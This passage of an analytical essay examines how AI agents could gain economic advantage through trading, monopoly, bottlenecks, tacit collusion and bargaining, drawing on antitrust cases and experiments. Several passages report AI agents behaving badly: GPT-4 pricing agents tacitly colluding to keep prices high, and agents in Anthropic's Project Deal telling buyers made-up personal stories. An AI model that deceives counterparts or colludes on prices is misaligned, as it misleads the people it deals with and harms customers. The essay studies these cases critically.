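American law generally lets people trade on conclusions they draw from public information, however large their advantage. For example, an agent could count the cars in satellite pictures of a retailer's car parks, predict a bad quarter and sell the shares without having to tell the buyer why.

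Insider trading differs in how the trader got the information. Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer, figured out the names of takeover targets from documents that disguised them and made a profit trading the targets' shares. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court closed much of that gap by holding that a lawyer who traded on a client's takeover plans had defrauded the source of the information. European Union law doesn't require a breach of duty in the same way, but it also allows trading on research that uses only public data.

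AI agents could find this rule harder to follow than people do. Banks separate the staff who advise on mergers from the staff who trade. But one agent might draft a merger contract for one client and manage another client's savings, with both sets of files in its memory. It would need to keep track of where each fact came from, because trading on an inference that relied on the merger file could be a crime.

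Manipulation means profiting from a false impression the trader creates. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders they plan to cancel, so that others see demand that isn't there. An agent with a strict side constraint against deception would not do this, and it wouldn't need to if its forecasts were good enough. Exchanges have separate safeguards against very fast trading, but these don't cap what an accurate forecaster may earn.

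### Why some profit always remains

Even when many good forecasters trade, prices can't include everything they know, so there is still something left to earn. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Research costs money. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody who paid for research could earn the cost back, so people would stop paying. Prices would then become less accurate, and research would be worth paying for again.

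In their model, traders choose whether to buy information or infer it from the price. The more traders buy it, the more the price reveals to everyone else, and the smaller the buyers' advantage. The market settles at the point where that advantage just covers the cost of the information. Some trades must also have nothing to do with information, such as sales by people who need cash for a house. Otherwise, the price would immediately reveal what the informed traders know, and they would earn nothing from it.

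So some profit remains for informed traders, but the least efficient of them only break even. To earn more, a trader has to spend less than its rivals to learn the same things, or learn things they can't. A single AI agent that forecast better than everyone else could do very well. If thousands of firms had the same agent, research would be cheap, prices would be more accurate and most of that extra profit would disappear. An agent's income from trading depends on its lead over other traders, who will increasingly be AI agents too.

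### Language models as traders

The start-up Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, the best-known series of live trading contests between language models. In the first contest, in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies. They started with a total of $60,000 and finished with $42,298, based on the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231. GPT-5 came last with $4,126, a loss of 59 percent, although Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62 percent.

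Nof1 then had eight models trade American technology shares in four contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models lost about a third of their capital overall. Grok 4.20 was the exception. According to Nof1's founder, quoted by ForkLog, it made money in all four contests and gained 12 percent on average.

A version of Grok 4.20 also entered Prediction Arena, where six models bet real money on Kalshi, an exchange that sells contracts on future events. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok was up 15.5 percent in early February but down 20 percent by 9 March. The other five models also lost money. Most of the settled bets were about the weather, so the test measured weather forecasting more than trading in general. On Polymarket, where the models could choose among all the bets, they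 lost only about 1 percent on average over a month, though one of them never traded.

Live contests can't be rerun, so Wang used a backtest, which replays past markets and lets an agent trade in them. A backtest can easily overstate an agent's skill. When Wang matched news to prices by date, a simple rule for trading on headlines gained 0.32 percent per trade, because it could trade on evening news at that afternoon's price. With the correct times, it lost 0.07 percent. Wang therefore released each headline only after its publication time, and also ran versions with the companies' names hidden so that the models couldn't rely on memory.

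Wang then split each agent's return into the part that came from market movements and popular investing styles, and the remainder, called alpha, which is the usual measure of skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The agents' choices did no better than shares picked at random from the same industry. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a ranking based on one run per model is unreliable.

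| Trial | Stake and duration | Result against a simple alternative | Is luck excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | $10,000 per model, 17 days | Four of six did worse than cash | No |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | $10,000 per model per contest, two weeks | Only 6 of 32 results beat cash | No |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi | $10,000 per model, 57 days | All six did worse than cash, losing 16.0% to 30.8% | Not for the ranking |
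| Barton and colleagues, novelty cryptocurrencies | Users' own money in 3,505 accounts, 21 days | 16.2% of accounts made a profit | Not for individual winners |
| Wang's backtest | $100,000 simulated, three periods of 10 to 12 months | No significant skill after allowing for market movements | Tested, and no skill found |
| Jia and colleagues' system | Simulated money, under six months | Gained 34.5%, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund | No |

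The apparent counterexample in the last row is an account that ran on fixed fallback rules, which favoured shares that had recently risen, as Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Its result therefore doesn't show that a language model picked winning shares. The account also fell further along the way than the index fund did.

An agent can beat an index without skill at picking shares. In a backtest on Chinese shares described in Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks*, five of ten models beat the main index, and one of them gained 85.3 percent while the index gained 36.9 percent. After the researchers removed the effects of market movements and investing styles, the best model had gained 0.2 percent from picking shares, and the other nine had lost money that way.

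The losses are too common for bad luck alone to explain. Many of the agents traded constantly, and every trade costs money. On prediction markets, the gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents on a contract that pays at most a dollar. The agents trading novelty cryptocurrencies paid 2.3 percent per trade. Barton and colleagues also followed a later group of agents that traded mostly with simulated money. They found that 15 percent were ahead in a given week, compared with 53 percent of comparable human traders. Fees explained only part of that group's losses.

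These trials probably understate what AI can do. Most of the live contests used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and Wang tested small and mid-sized models. Jim Moran, who tracks such contests, told Business Standard that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, which has private research and lower trading costs. Even then, it would be unclear how much of the profit came from the agent.

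### AI forecasters catch up

AI systems have made much clearer progress at forecasting. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that human professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants had spent four months predicting outcomes such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

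The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A win in one cup could have been luck, and the world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing start-ups, compares such wins to exhibition results. But other evidence also suggests that AI forecasts well. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI does less well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a crash. An agent planning a large investment would need to answer many such questions.

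A system that wins a forecasting cup won't necessarily profit from trading, because its forecasts would have to be more accurate than the market price, not just the other entrants' forecasts, and by enough to cover costs. Good human forecasters also trade in these markets, so the price may already reflect much of the information a system at their level would use.

Some developers nevertheless report large gains. The start-up FutureSearch made 6 percent on $100,000 at Kalshi between June and September, which is too short a record to judge by. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. A gambler with no skill, making fair bets, has at most about one chance in 55,000 of doing that. But Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users,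 so a few might manage it by luck if enough tried. The individual bets would be more informative than the total, because thousands of modest wins would be strong evidence of skill, unlike a string of all-or-nothing bets.

Even a forecaster with real skill would soon reach the capacity limit in markets this small. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) looked at arbitrage on Polymarket, where a trader buys a combination of bets that must pay out more than it costs. The traders it studied made about $39.6 million in total, roughly what Medallion would earn in five days at $2.9 billion a year. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI forecasters to dominate these markets soon, leaving little for ordinary users. The AI forecasters would then be competing mostly with one another.

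The largest gains may never become public. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but he expects that when one does, "you will not hear about it for a while." Traders have good reason to keep a working strategy secret, as Renaissance has done, while start-ups selling forecasts have an incentive to advertise even a lucky run.

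## Monopoly and bottlenecks: the Alcoa case

Rivals held down earnings in both the simulated vending business and trading, a problem that a monopoly avoids. For decades the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only American producer of new aluminium. It broke the law in some of those years, but in most of them it mainly built more capacity, and built it sooner, than anyone else was willing to. Alcoa is a good case for judging how close an agent could get to a monopoly by honest and lawful means.

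### How Alcoa kept the market to itself

Judge Learned Hand set out Alcoa's history in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall found a cheap way to extract aluminium with electricity, and his patent gave the firm a legal monopoly until 1906. An exclusive licence to a second patent, on a process that needed no outside heat, kept rivals out until 1909. Governments grant patents to reward invention, so an honest AI agent could use them too, although American law still requires a human inventor.

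Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, and water power was usually the cheapest source. From 1895 Alcoa signed contracts with power companies, at least three of which promised not to supply any other aluminium maker. It also joined four cartels in which foreign producers agreed to limit their American sales or not sell there at all. The government sued in 1912, and Alcoa accepted a court order against these arrangements. It failed to mention several other restrictive power contracts. Alcoa said it had forgotten them, and the trial judge in the later case believed it.

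After 1912 anyone could legally make aluminium in the United States, but only Alcoa did. It went from two plants to five, and its output rose from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934. It kept building before customers needed the metal. Suppose demand is about to grow by the output of one smelter. If Alcoa has already built that smelter, a newcomer who builds another will add metal that nobody wants at the current price, and the price will fall. The newcomer, with untrained staff and no regular customers, will probably lose money first, so it stays out of the market. An AI agent that forecasts demand better than its rivals could use the same strategy, but construction time would slow it as much as it slowed Alcoa.

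Alcoa also bought sites for water power and deposits of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. By the end of the 1920s it controlled 32 operations in 11 countries, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

Alcoa's market share depends on what counts as the market. The trial judge arrived at 33 percent by counting recycled scrap as competition and leaving out the metal that Alcoa used in its own products. Including that metal raised the figure to 64 percent, and excluding scrap as well raised it to over 90 percent. Hand chose the last figure, reasoning that Alcoa had made the metal that later returned as scrap and could allow for its return when deciding how much to produce. He thought 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, 64 percent doubtful and 33 percent certainly too little.

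### Hand's ruling

The government sued again in 1937, this time asking a court to break Alcoa up. Too few Supreme Court justices were eligible to hear the appeal, so it went to Hand and two colleagues.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids firms to "monopolize", which Hand distinguished from merely having a monopoly. A firm may have a monopoly because the market has room for only one plant, or because it outlasted its competitors through "superior skill, foresight and industry". Hand wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins".

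Alcoa thought this described it. Hand was willing to assume that the company had behaved decently after 1912, but he still held it liable. He reasoned that nothing had forced Alcoa to keep doubling its capacity before others could enter, and he could think of no more effective way to exclude them than "progressively to embrace each new opportunity as it opened". Because Alcoa had meant to keep the whole market and had done so, the government did not need to prove any worse motive.

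The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile, since building early in the expectation of demand looks a lot like foresight and industry. Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, complained in a 1961 talk that the court had condemned Alcoa for being too good a competitor. The best defense of Hand is that he meant the exception for firms that could not avoid a monopoly, and Alcoa had sought one. His reasons also went beyond prices. He considered it irrelevant that Alcoa had earned only about 10 percent a year on its capital, and he believed that Congress had also wanted to end great concentrations of capital because individuals were helpless before them. The worry about AI agents accumulating power is much closer to that concern than to a concern about high prices.

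Hand did not object to the purchases of ore and water power, which were lawful if Alcoa honestly expected to need them and unlawful if it only wanted to keep them from others. Their legality therefore depended on what its executives had intended. The chairman, Arthur Davis, testified for seven weeks. The trial judge believed him, and Hand saw no basis for overruling the judge. If an AI agent made such a purchase, a court might have its written reasoning from that day. This could settle the question faster, provided the writing reflects the agent's actual reasons.

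Alcoa did worse in court on its "price squeeze". It sold raw metal to independent firms that rolled it into sheet, and competed with them by selling its own sheet. It charged so much for the metal, and so little for the sheet, that a firm with the same rolling costs as Alcoa could make only 0.84 cents a pound on coiled sheet between 1925 and 1932. Over the next five years, after the Justice Department started investigating, the figure was 4.7 cents. In 31 of the 112 comparisons that Hand examined, the competing firm would have had no margin. He held that the squeeze was unlawful at least by 1932, because the rolling firms' complaints had made its effect clear to Alcoa.

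Hand postponed the question of a break-up because the war had transformed the industry. By 1944 the government owned aluminium plants that could produce 1,293 million pounds a year, while Alcoa's own plants could produce 828 million. After the war the government sold most of its plants to two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser. They could hardly have started so quickly without plants that taxpayers had already paid for, although EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act* credits the ruling with bringing in more competitors.

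### What a monopolist may do now

American courts have since become more tolerant of monopolies that grow through good business. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against the chemical company DuPont, which had a cheaper way of making a white pigment and was building enough capacity to take most of the growth in demand. The commission accepted the expansion as a reasonable response to DuPont's lower costs. Alcoa's main strategy might well be lawful today.

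The U.S. Supreme Court stated the modern view most clearly in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to let rival telephone companies use its local network. The rivals complained that Verizon filled their orders late, and a law firm that bought service from one of them sued under the Sherman Act and lost. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful. He called it "an important element of the free-market system", as vLex's *Supreme Court Hangs Up On A Call To Use Antitrust Law* notes. A firm breaks section 2 of the Act only if it gains or keeps its monopoly through exclusionary conduct, such as contracts that lock rivals out for no good business reason.

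Scalia argued that the hope of earning monopoly profits, at least briefly, leads people to take risks and invent things. He also worried that courts would mistake hard competition for abuse and so discourage the behavior that antitrust law exists to protect. In Verizon's case, regulators had already imposed fines. Hand had feared the opposite mistake, that courts would let one firm keep a market simply because no single act looked wrong.

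Under Scalia's rule, an agent that made the best product year after year could keep the whole market and charge what buyers would pay. His argument works best if high profits eventually attract a challenger who succeeds. This has usually happened when the leader was a human firm, because founders retire and large organizations get complacent. If an agent improved faster than its challengers, the "short time" might last indefinitely. This is a guess about future systems. As in trading, the agent would also need a lead that its rivals couldn't buy.

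### Bottlenecks

A firm can also gain power over others by owning a bottleneck, something they must use and cannot easily replace. The classic American example is the Supreme Court case *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912).

Twenty-four railway lines met at St. Louis, but none ran through it, because the Mississippi lay in the way. Goods could cross only by the Eads Bridge, the Merchants' Bridge or a ferry that carried railway cars. The bridges were open to any railway that paid the toll. But a train could reach them only over short connecting lines, whose owners could set their own terms.

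Starting in 1889, a group of railways formed the Terminal Railroad Association and bought all three crossings, along with their connecting lines. Congress had tried to prevent this by barring shareholders in other bridge companies from owning the Merchants' Bridge, but it later repealed the ban, and the association soon took control of the bridge. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company to secure its own route in, the association bid against it until the share price was absurdly high, and then let it join. Eventually 14 railways owned the whole system. The other ten had to use it, and any owner could veto an application to join.

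The Court accepted that a shared terminal was efficient, and said that a group of companies may ordinarily keep a terminal to themselves because others can build their own. But it thought the river and hills at St. Louis made building another impractical. It ordered the owners to admit any railway to joint ownership on fair terms, and to let railways that preferred not to join use the terminal on nearly equal terms. It would break up the system only if the owners couldn't agree on such a plan. The Court probably exaggerated how hard it was to build another route into the city, since an electric railway had opened its own bridge in 1910 and the city was building another.

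The St. Louis owners had joined forces to buy every crossing, whereas a single firm that built the only crossing itself would be in a stronger position. For some decades, lower courts thought even a lawful monopolist had to share an "essential facility". In a 1983 case against the telephone company AT&T, an appeals court set four conditions for this duty: the monopolist controls the facility, a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist refuses access, and granting access is feasible. But Scalia wrote in *Trinko* that the Supreme Court had never recognised this doctrine, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* says the ruling left the doctrine's future in doubt.

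A sole owner now has to share mainly when a statute or regulator requires it, as with telephone networks, or when a court orders it to remedy a violation. An owner may also be liable if it ends a profitable arrangement with a competitor only to hurt that competitor, as a ski company in Aspen did in the 1970s. American law therefore has no general version of Nozick's exception for the only water hole in the desert. If the software firm's land were the only site near the substation, the firm could usually refuse to sell it to a rival.

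### Standard Oil's railway rates

Large firms can also get better terms from suppliers, which helps them grow larger. According to Ron Chernow's *Titan* (1998), John D. Rockefeller's partner at Standard Oil, Henry Flagler, promised the Lake Shore railway 60 carloads of oil a day in 1870. In return, Standard paid $1.65 a barrel, instead of the official rate of $2.40, to bring crude oil to Cleveland and ship refined oil to New York. The railway saved money too, because full trains running on a schedule cut the round trip from 30 days to about 10, so it needed a third as many cars.

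A discount like this could be honest. But in 1872 Standard joined the South Improvement Company, a scheme in which railways would have paid members a rebate on their own shipments and a share of what competitors paid to ship theirs. Pennsylvania revoked the company's charter within months, before any oil moved under the scheme. Meanwhile, Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. The journalist Ida Tarbell believed the threat of the rebates had frightened them into selling, but Rockefeller denied it.

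In 1887 Congress banned railways from favouring one shipper over another, and in 1903 it made shippers who accepted rebates liable too. Bulk discounts on goods remain legal in most cases, particularly where large orders cost less to supply. An agent that could predict its needs accurately would be a valuable customer, because it could commit to buying steady volumes and meet that commitment.

Historians still disagree about whether Standard also used predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to ruin a competitor and then raising prices. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that the trial record contained no good evidence of this. He also thought predatory pricing would have been foolish, because buying competitors would be cheaper. If Standard sold 90 percent of the oil and cut its price to a dollar a barrel below cost, it would lose nine dollars for every dollar its competitors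 lost. In 2007 James Dalton and Louis Esposito reexamined the record and found considerable evidence of predatory price cuts. McGee's arithmetic also leaves out the effect on other competitors, who may sell their companies to Standard for less after watching one go bankrupt.

Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), someone who sues over low prices must show that the prices were below the seller's costs and that it was likely to recover its losses later. An agent with lower costs than its rivals could therefore undercut them, and even drive them out of business, without breaking this rule.

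### Buying competitors one at a time

Buying a competitor requires no lies or threats, and the owner gets paid. Congress requires buyers to report large mergers in advance so that the authorities can block harmful ones. Since February 2026, the basic reporting threshold has been $133.9 million. It applies to the total the buyer would hold in each company, so a buyer can't avoid reporting by purchasing one large company in stages. But a buyer could acquire a hundred separate $10 million companies without reporting any of the purchases.

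Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 unreported acquisitions worth over $1 million each between 2010 and 2019, according to a 2021 count by the Federal Trade Commission. Many were probably harmless. The economist Thomas Wollmann found better evidence of harm among American kidney dialysis clinics. The commission often challenged reportable deals that would have left a town with few competing clinics, but almost never challenged similar deals that were exempt from reporting.

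The law against anticompetitive mergers applies to deals of any size, and under the antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, staff are supposed to consider a whole series of purchases together. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners over its purchases of more than a dozen medical practices in Texas. But the agencies have to notice the pattern, and without merger filings they rely mostly on complaints.

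Someone has to find each small company, inspect its accounts and negotiate with its owner, and that labor currently limits how many one buyer can take over. An agent could do much of it for hundreds of companies at once. It would still need the money to buy them, and the last few owners in a town could demand a high price once they realized that one buyer was acquiring the others.

### High prices without an agreement

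Firms can avoid competing without merging. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high by reacting to one another, without agreeing to anything. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each earns $500 a day at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes nearly all the customers and earns an extra $500 a day until its rival responds. After that, both earn close to nothing. Undercutting therefore yields an extra $3,500 if the rival takes a week to respond, but only about $20 if it responds within an hour. Quick reactions make high prices easier to maintain, and software reacts far faster than a station manager.

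Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It doesn't cover two sellers who only watch each other's posted prices, because they have not agreed to anything. The standard justification comes from the legal scholar Donald Turner, who argued in 1962 that a court cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices when setting its own. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that keeping prices high in the expectation that others will do the same amounts to an agreement, and that the remedy is for the sellers to compete. But as a judge in 2015 he applied the usual rule and decided against customers who had accused mobile phone companies of fixing the price of text messages.

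Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether software could learn tacit collusion by itself, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They could not communicate, knew nothing about the market in advance and had no instruction to collude. Each remembered only the last round's prices and learned by trial and error which choices paid. The researchers measured the outcome as

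(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means the programs did as well as a single monopolist. The results were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then returned to high prices within several rounds. With four sellers instead of two, the score was still 0.56.

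These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real shop would lose a lot of money on bad prices in that time. Language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents charged well above the competitive price and often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. Agents given slightly different instructions, which said that lower prices usually bring in more sales, charged much less, though still more than competitive sellers would.

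Later experiments suggest that this collusion breaks down fairly easily. Jussi Keppo and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that matched agents charged 22 percent above the competitive price, but only 10 percent above when one was less patient than the other, and 7 percent when one had less data. Adding sellers also reduced prices, but using models of different sizes did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. If many firms used similar agents, real markets might look more like the matched pairs.

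The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from price patterns, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on software that several competitors share. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a settlement with the Justice Department to limit its use of landlords' private data. A New York law in force since December 2025 treats landlords who set rents using such shared recommendations as having agreed not to compete. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data if they are part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the recommended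 price.

Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate agents read each other's public prices. An agent that would refuse to join a cartel like those seen in Vending-Bench could still learn that cutting prices isn't profitable, and customers would be no better off than under a cartel.

### Google's search defaults

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid Apple billions of dollars a year for this. The contracts involved no threats, and Apple agreed to them willingly.

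Mehta set the remedies in 2025. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, explains that Google's default contracts may now last only a year, and that Google must share its web index and some user search data with qualified competitors. It must also license its search results to them, though in the first year a competitor may use these for at most 40 percent of its queries. But Google may still pay to be the default. Mehta accepted that nobody else could outbid it, so Sharma expects little from the limits on contracts and thinks any real competition will have to come from the shared data and results. Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system.

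The sharing has been slow to start. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy rules or who counted as a competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In October Mehta said he was increasingly concerned about the delays (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). There is also a dispute over whether AI companies such as OpenAI should benefit. Google says they are succeeding without its help, but in November the committee overseeing the remedies told Mehta that Google could safely license results to them (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026).

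Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned and says Apple chose the better product. The Justice Department wants to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. A group of states wants Google banned from paying to be the default, because otherwise it can buy that position "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued. In a separate case about Google's advertising technology, another judge has also ordered Google to open up its system and refused to break it up.

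The Alcoa case took eight years from complaint to ruling. That delay was tolerable when a competitor needed years to build a smelter. An AI-run software business could win one market and move into the next before a court had finished hearing witnesses. Antitrust enforcement therefore depends more than it appears to on firms growing at the pace of human-run businesses.

### What an honest agent could copy

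The table applies current American law to an agent that also avoids lies and coercion.

| Method | Could the agent use it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and lower costs | Yes | Patents expire and rivals catch up |
| Building ahead of demand | Probably, even as a monopolist | Idle plant if the forecast is wrong |
| Buying ore, land or power sites | Yes, if it expects to need them | Sellers raise their prices |
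| Bulk discounts | Yes, where large orders save the supplier money | The supplier's actual savings |
| Payments on competitors' shipments | No | Law on rebates and exclusion |
| Exclusive supply or default contracts | Often while small, rarely as a monopolist | Size of the firm |
| Many small acquisitions | Yes, unless they harm competition | Money and holdouts |
| Matching rivals' high prices | Yes, without any agreement | New or impatient sellers |
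| Cartels | No | Law on agreements |

The law on exclusive contracts is the hardest for an agent to follow, because whether a contract is legal can depend on how large the firm has become. A small search engine could legally sign the contract that got Google into trouble. An agent would need to keep estimating its firm's market share and stop using some contracts as the share grew. In Alcoa's case, two courts used the same sales figures, but one put the company's market share at a third and the other at nine-tenths. An agent trying to keep expanding would have a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

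## Bargaining and contracts: Anthropic's Project Deal

Alcoa negotiated a price for its water power, its ore and its second patent. An agent that bargained better than the other side would gain a little on every such deal, even without a monopoly or a better product. The most realistic test of this so far is Anthropic's Project Deal, which was run in an office with used goods.

### Sixty-nine employees and a broken bicycle

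In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long classifieds market among 69 employees in San Francisco, which it describes in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

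Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew about the difference until the end. People handed over the goods in only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

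Opus agents got better results than Haiku agents. In the mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

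The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Some participants wanted their agent to seem nice to their colleagues, while one told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had initially asked for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

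### How far to trust the results

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, so the better model probably caused the extra deals. The cause of the price gaps is less certain, because the items sold and their buyers weren't chosen at random. Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers rather than at haggling with them. The participants were also coworkers who volunteered and spent small sums of their employer's money, and both models came from the same company.

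The null results don't rule out sizable effects. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but its p-value of 0.778 means the data are consistent with anything from about $3.30 less to $4.40 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers more than the better model did. Likewise, 17 out of 28 people preferred Opus, which is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

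*Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's sequel, supports the finding about instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcomes of the negotiations more than the instructions did. The agents' biggest handicap was knowing too little about their owners' tastes. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

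Some of the agents in Project Deal made false claims. One participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it pleaded for a bicycle because, it said, its boots had holes in them. That was harmless among colleagues who knew they were dealing with AI. Another agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was imitating a person online. An agent required to be strictly honest couldn't tell such stories, so it would need some other source of advantage.

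### Patience

One such source is being able to wait. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Delay makes the money worth less to both. If a player's discount factor is 0.90, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to them now.

Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Each of them has to offer the other just enough to make waiting a round pointless:

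1 − x = d2·y

1 − y = d1·x

Here d1 and d2 are the two discount factors. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.99 and player 2 has one of 0.90, player 1 gets 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92 percent of the money. Player 1 would still get about 91 percent if player 2 made the first proposal. Two players with discount factors of 0.90 would split the money 53 to 47.

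Player 1 can get this split without bluffing. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) explains that any other split could also be stable if a player could insist on it and refuse everything less. But refusing an offer that falls only slightly short would leave that player worse off than accepting it, so the other side has no reason to believe the threat. Ray proves that only one split remains once such threats are excluded.

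AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so one more round costs either side almost nothing. This doesn't help the side that is in a hurry. As the rounds get shorter, player 1's share approaches

r2 / (r1 + r2)

where r1 and r2 are the rates at which delay costs each side money. With the figures above, that is still 91 percent. A firm with plenty of cash can wait longer than a landowner with a tax bill due on Friday, whichever of them has the cleverer agent. The advantage also feeds itself, because a firm that gets better terms has more cash for the next negotiation.

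Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower, they get everything. An agent might spend a fraction of a cent on a round that takes a person half an hour, so taken literally, the model would leave the person with nothing. The model leaves out the fact that people walk away from insulting offers, but it still suggests that people who value their time will often settle early.

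Language models respond to patience too, though less than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. In the main experiments, they told both agents how much value each side lost with each round of delay. A patient buyer (discount factor 0.9) facing an impatient seller (0.4) got 70.9 percent of the gains, while the theory predicted about 91 percent. When the discount factors were swapped, the buyer got 40.2 percent, while the theory predicted 13 percent. The researchers also compared how patience, model strength, who went first, and the buyer's private knowledge of demand affected the buyer's share. Patience had by far the largest effect, but the four factors together explained only 15 percent of the variation.

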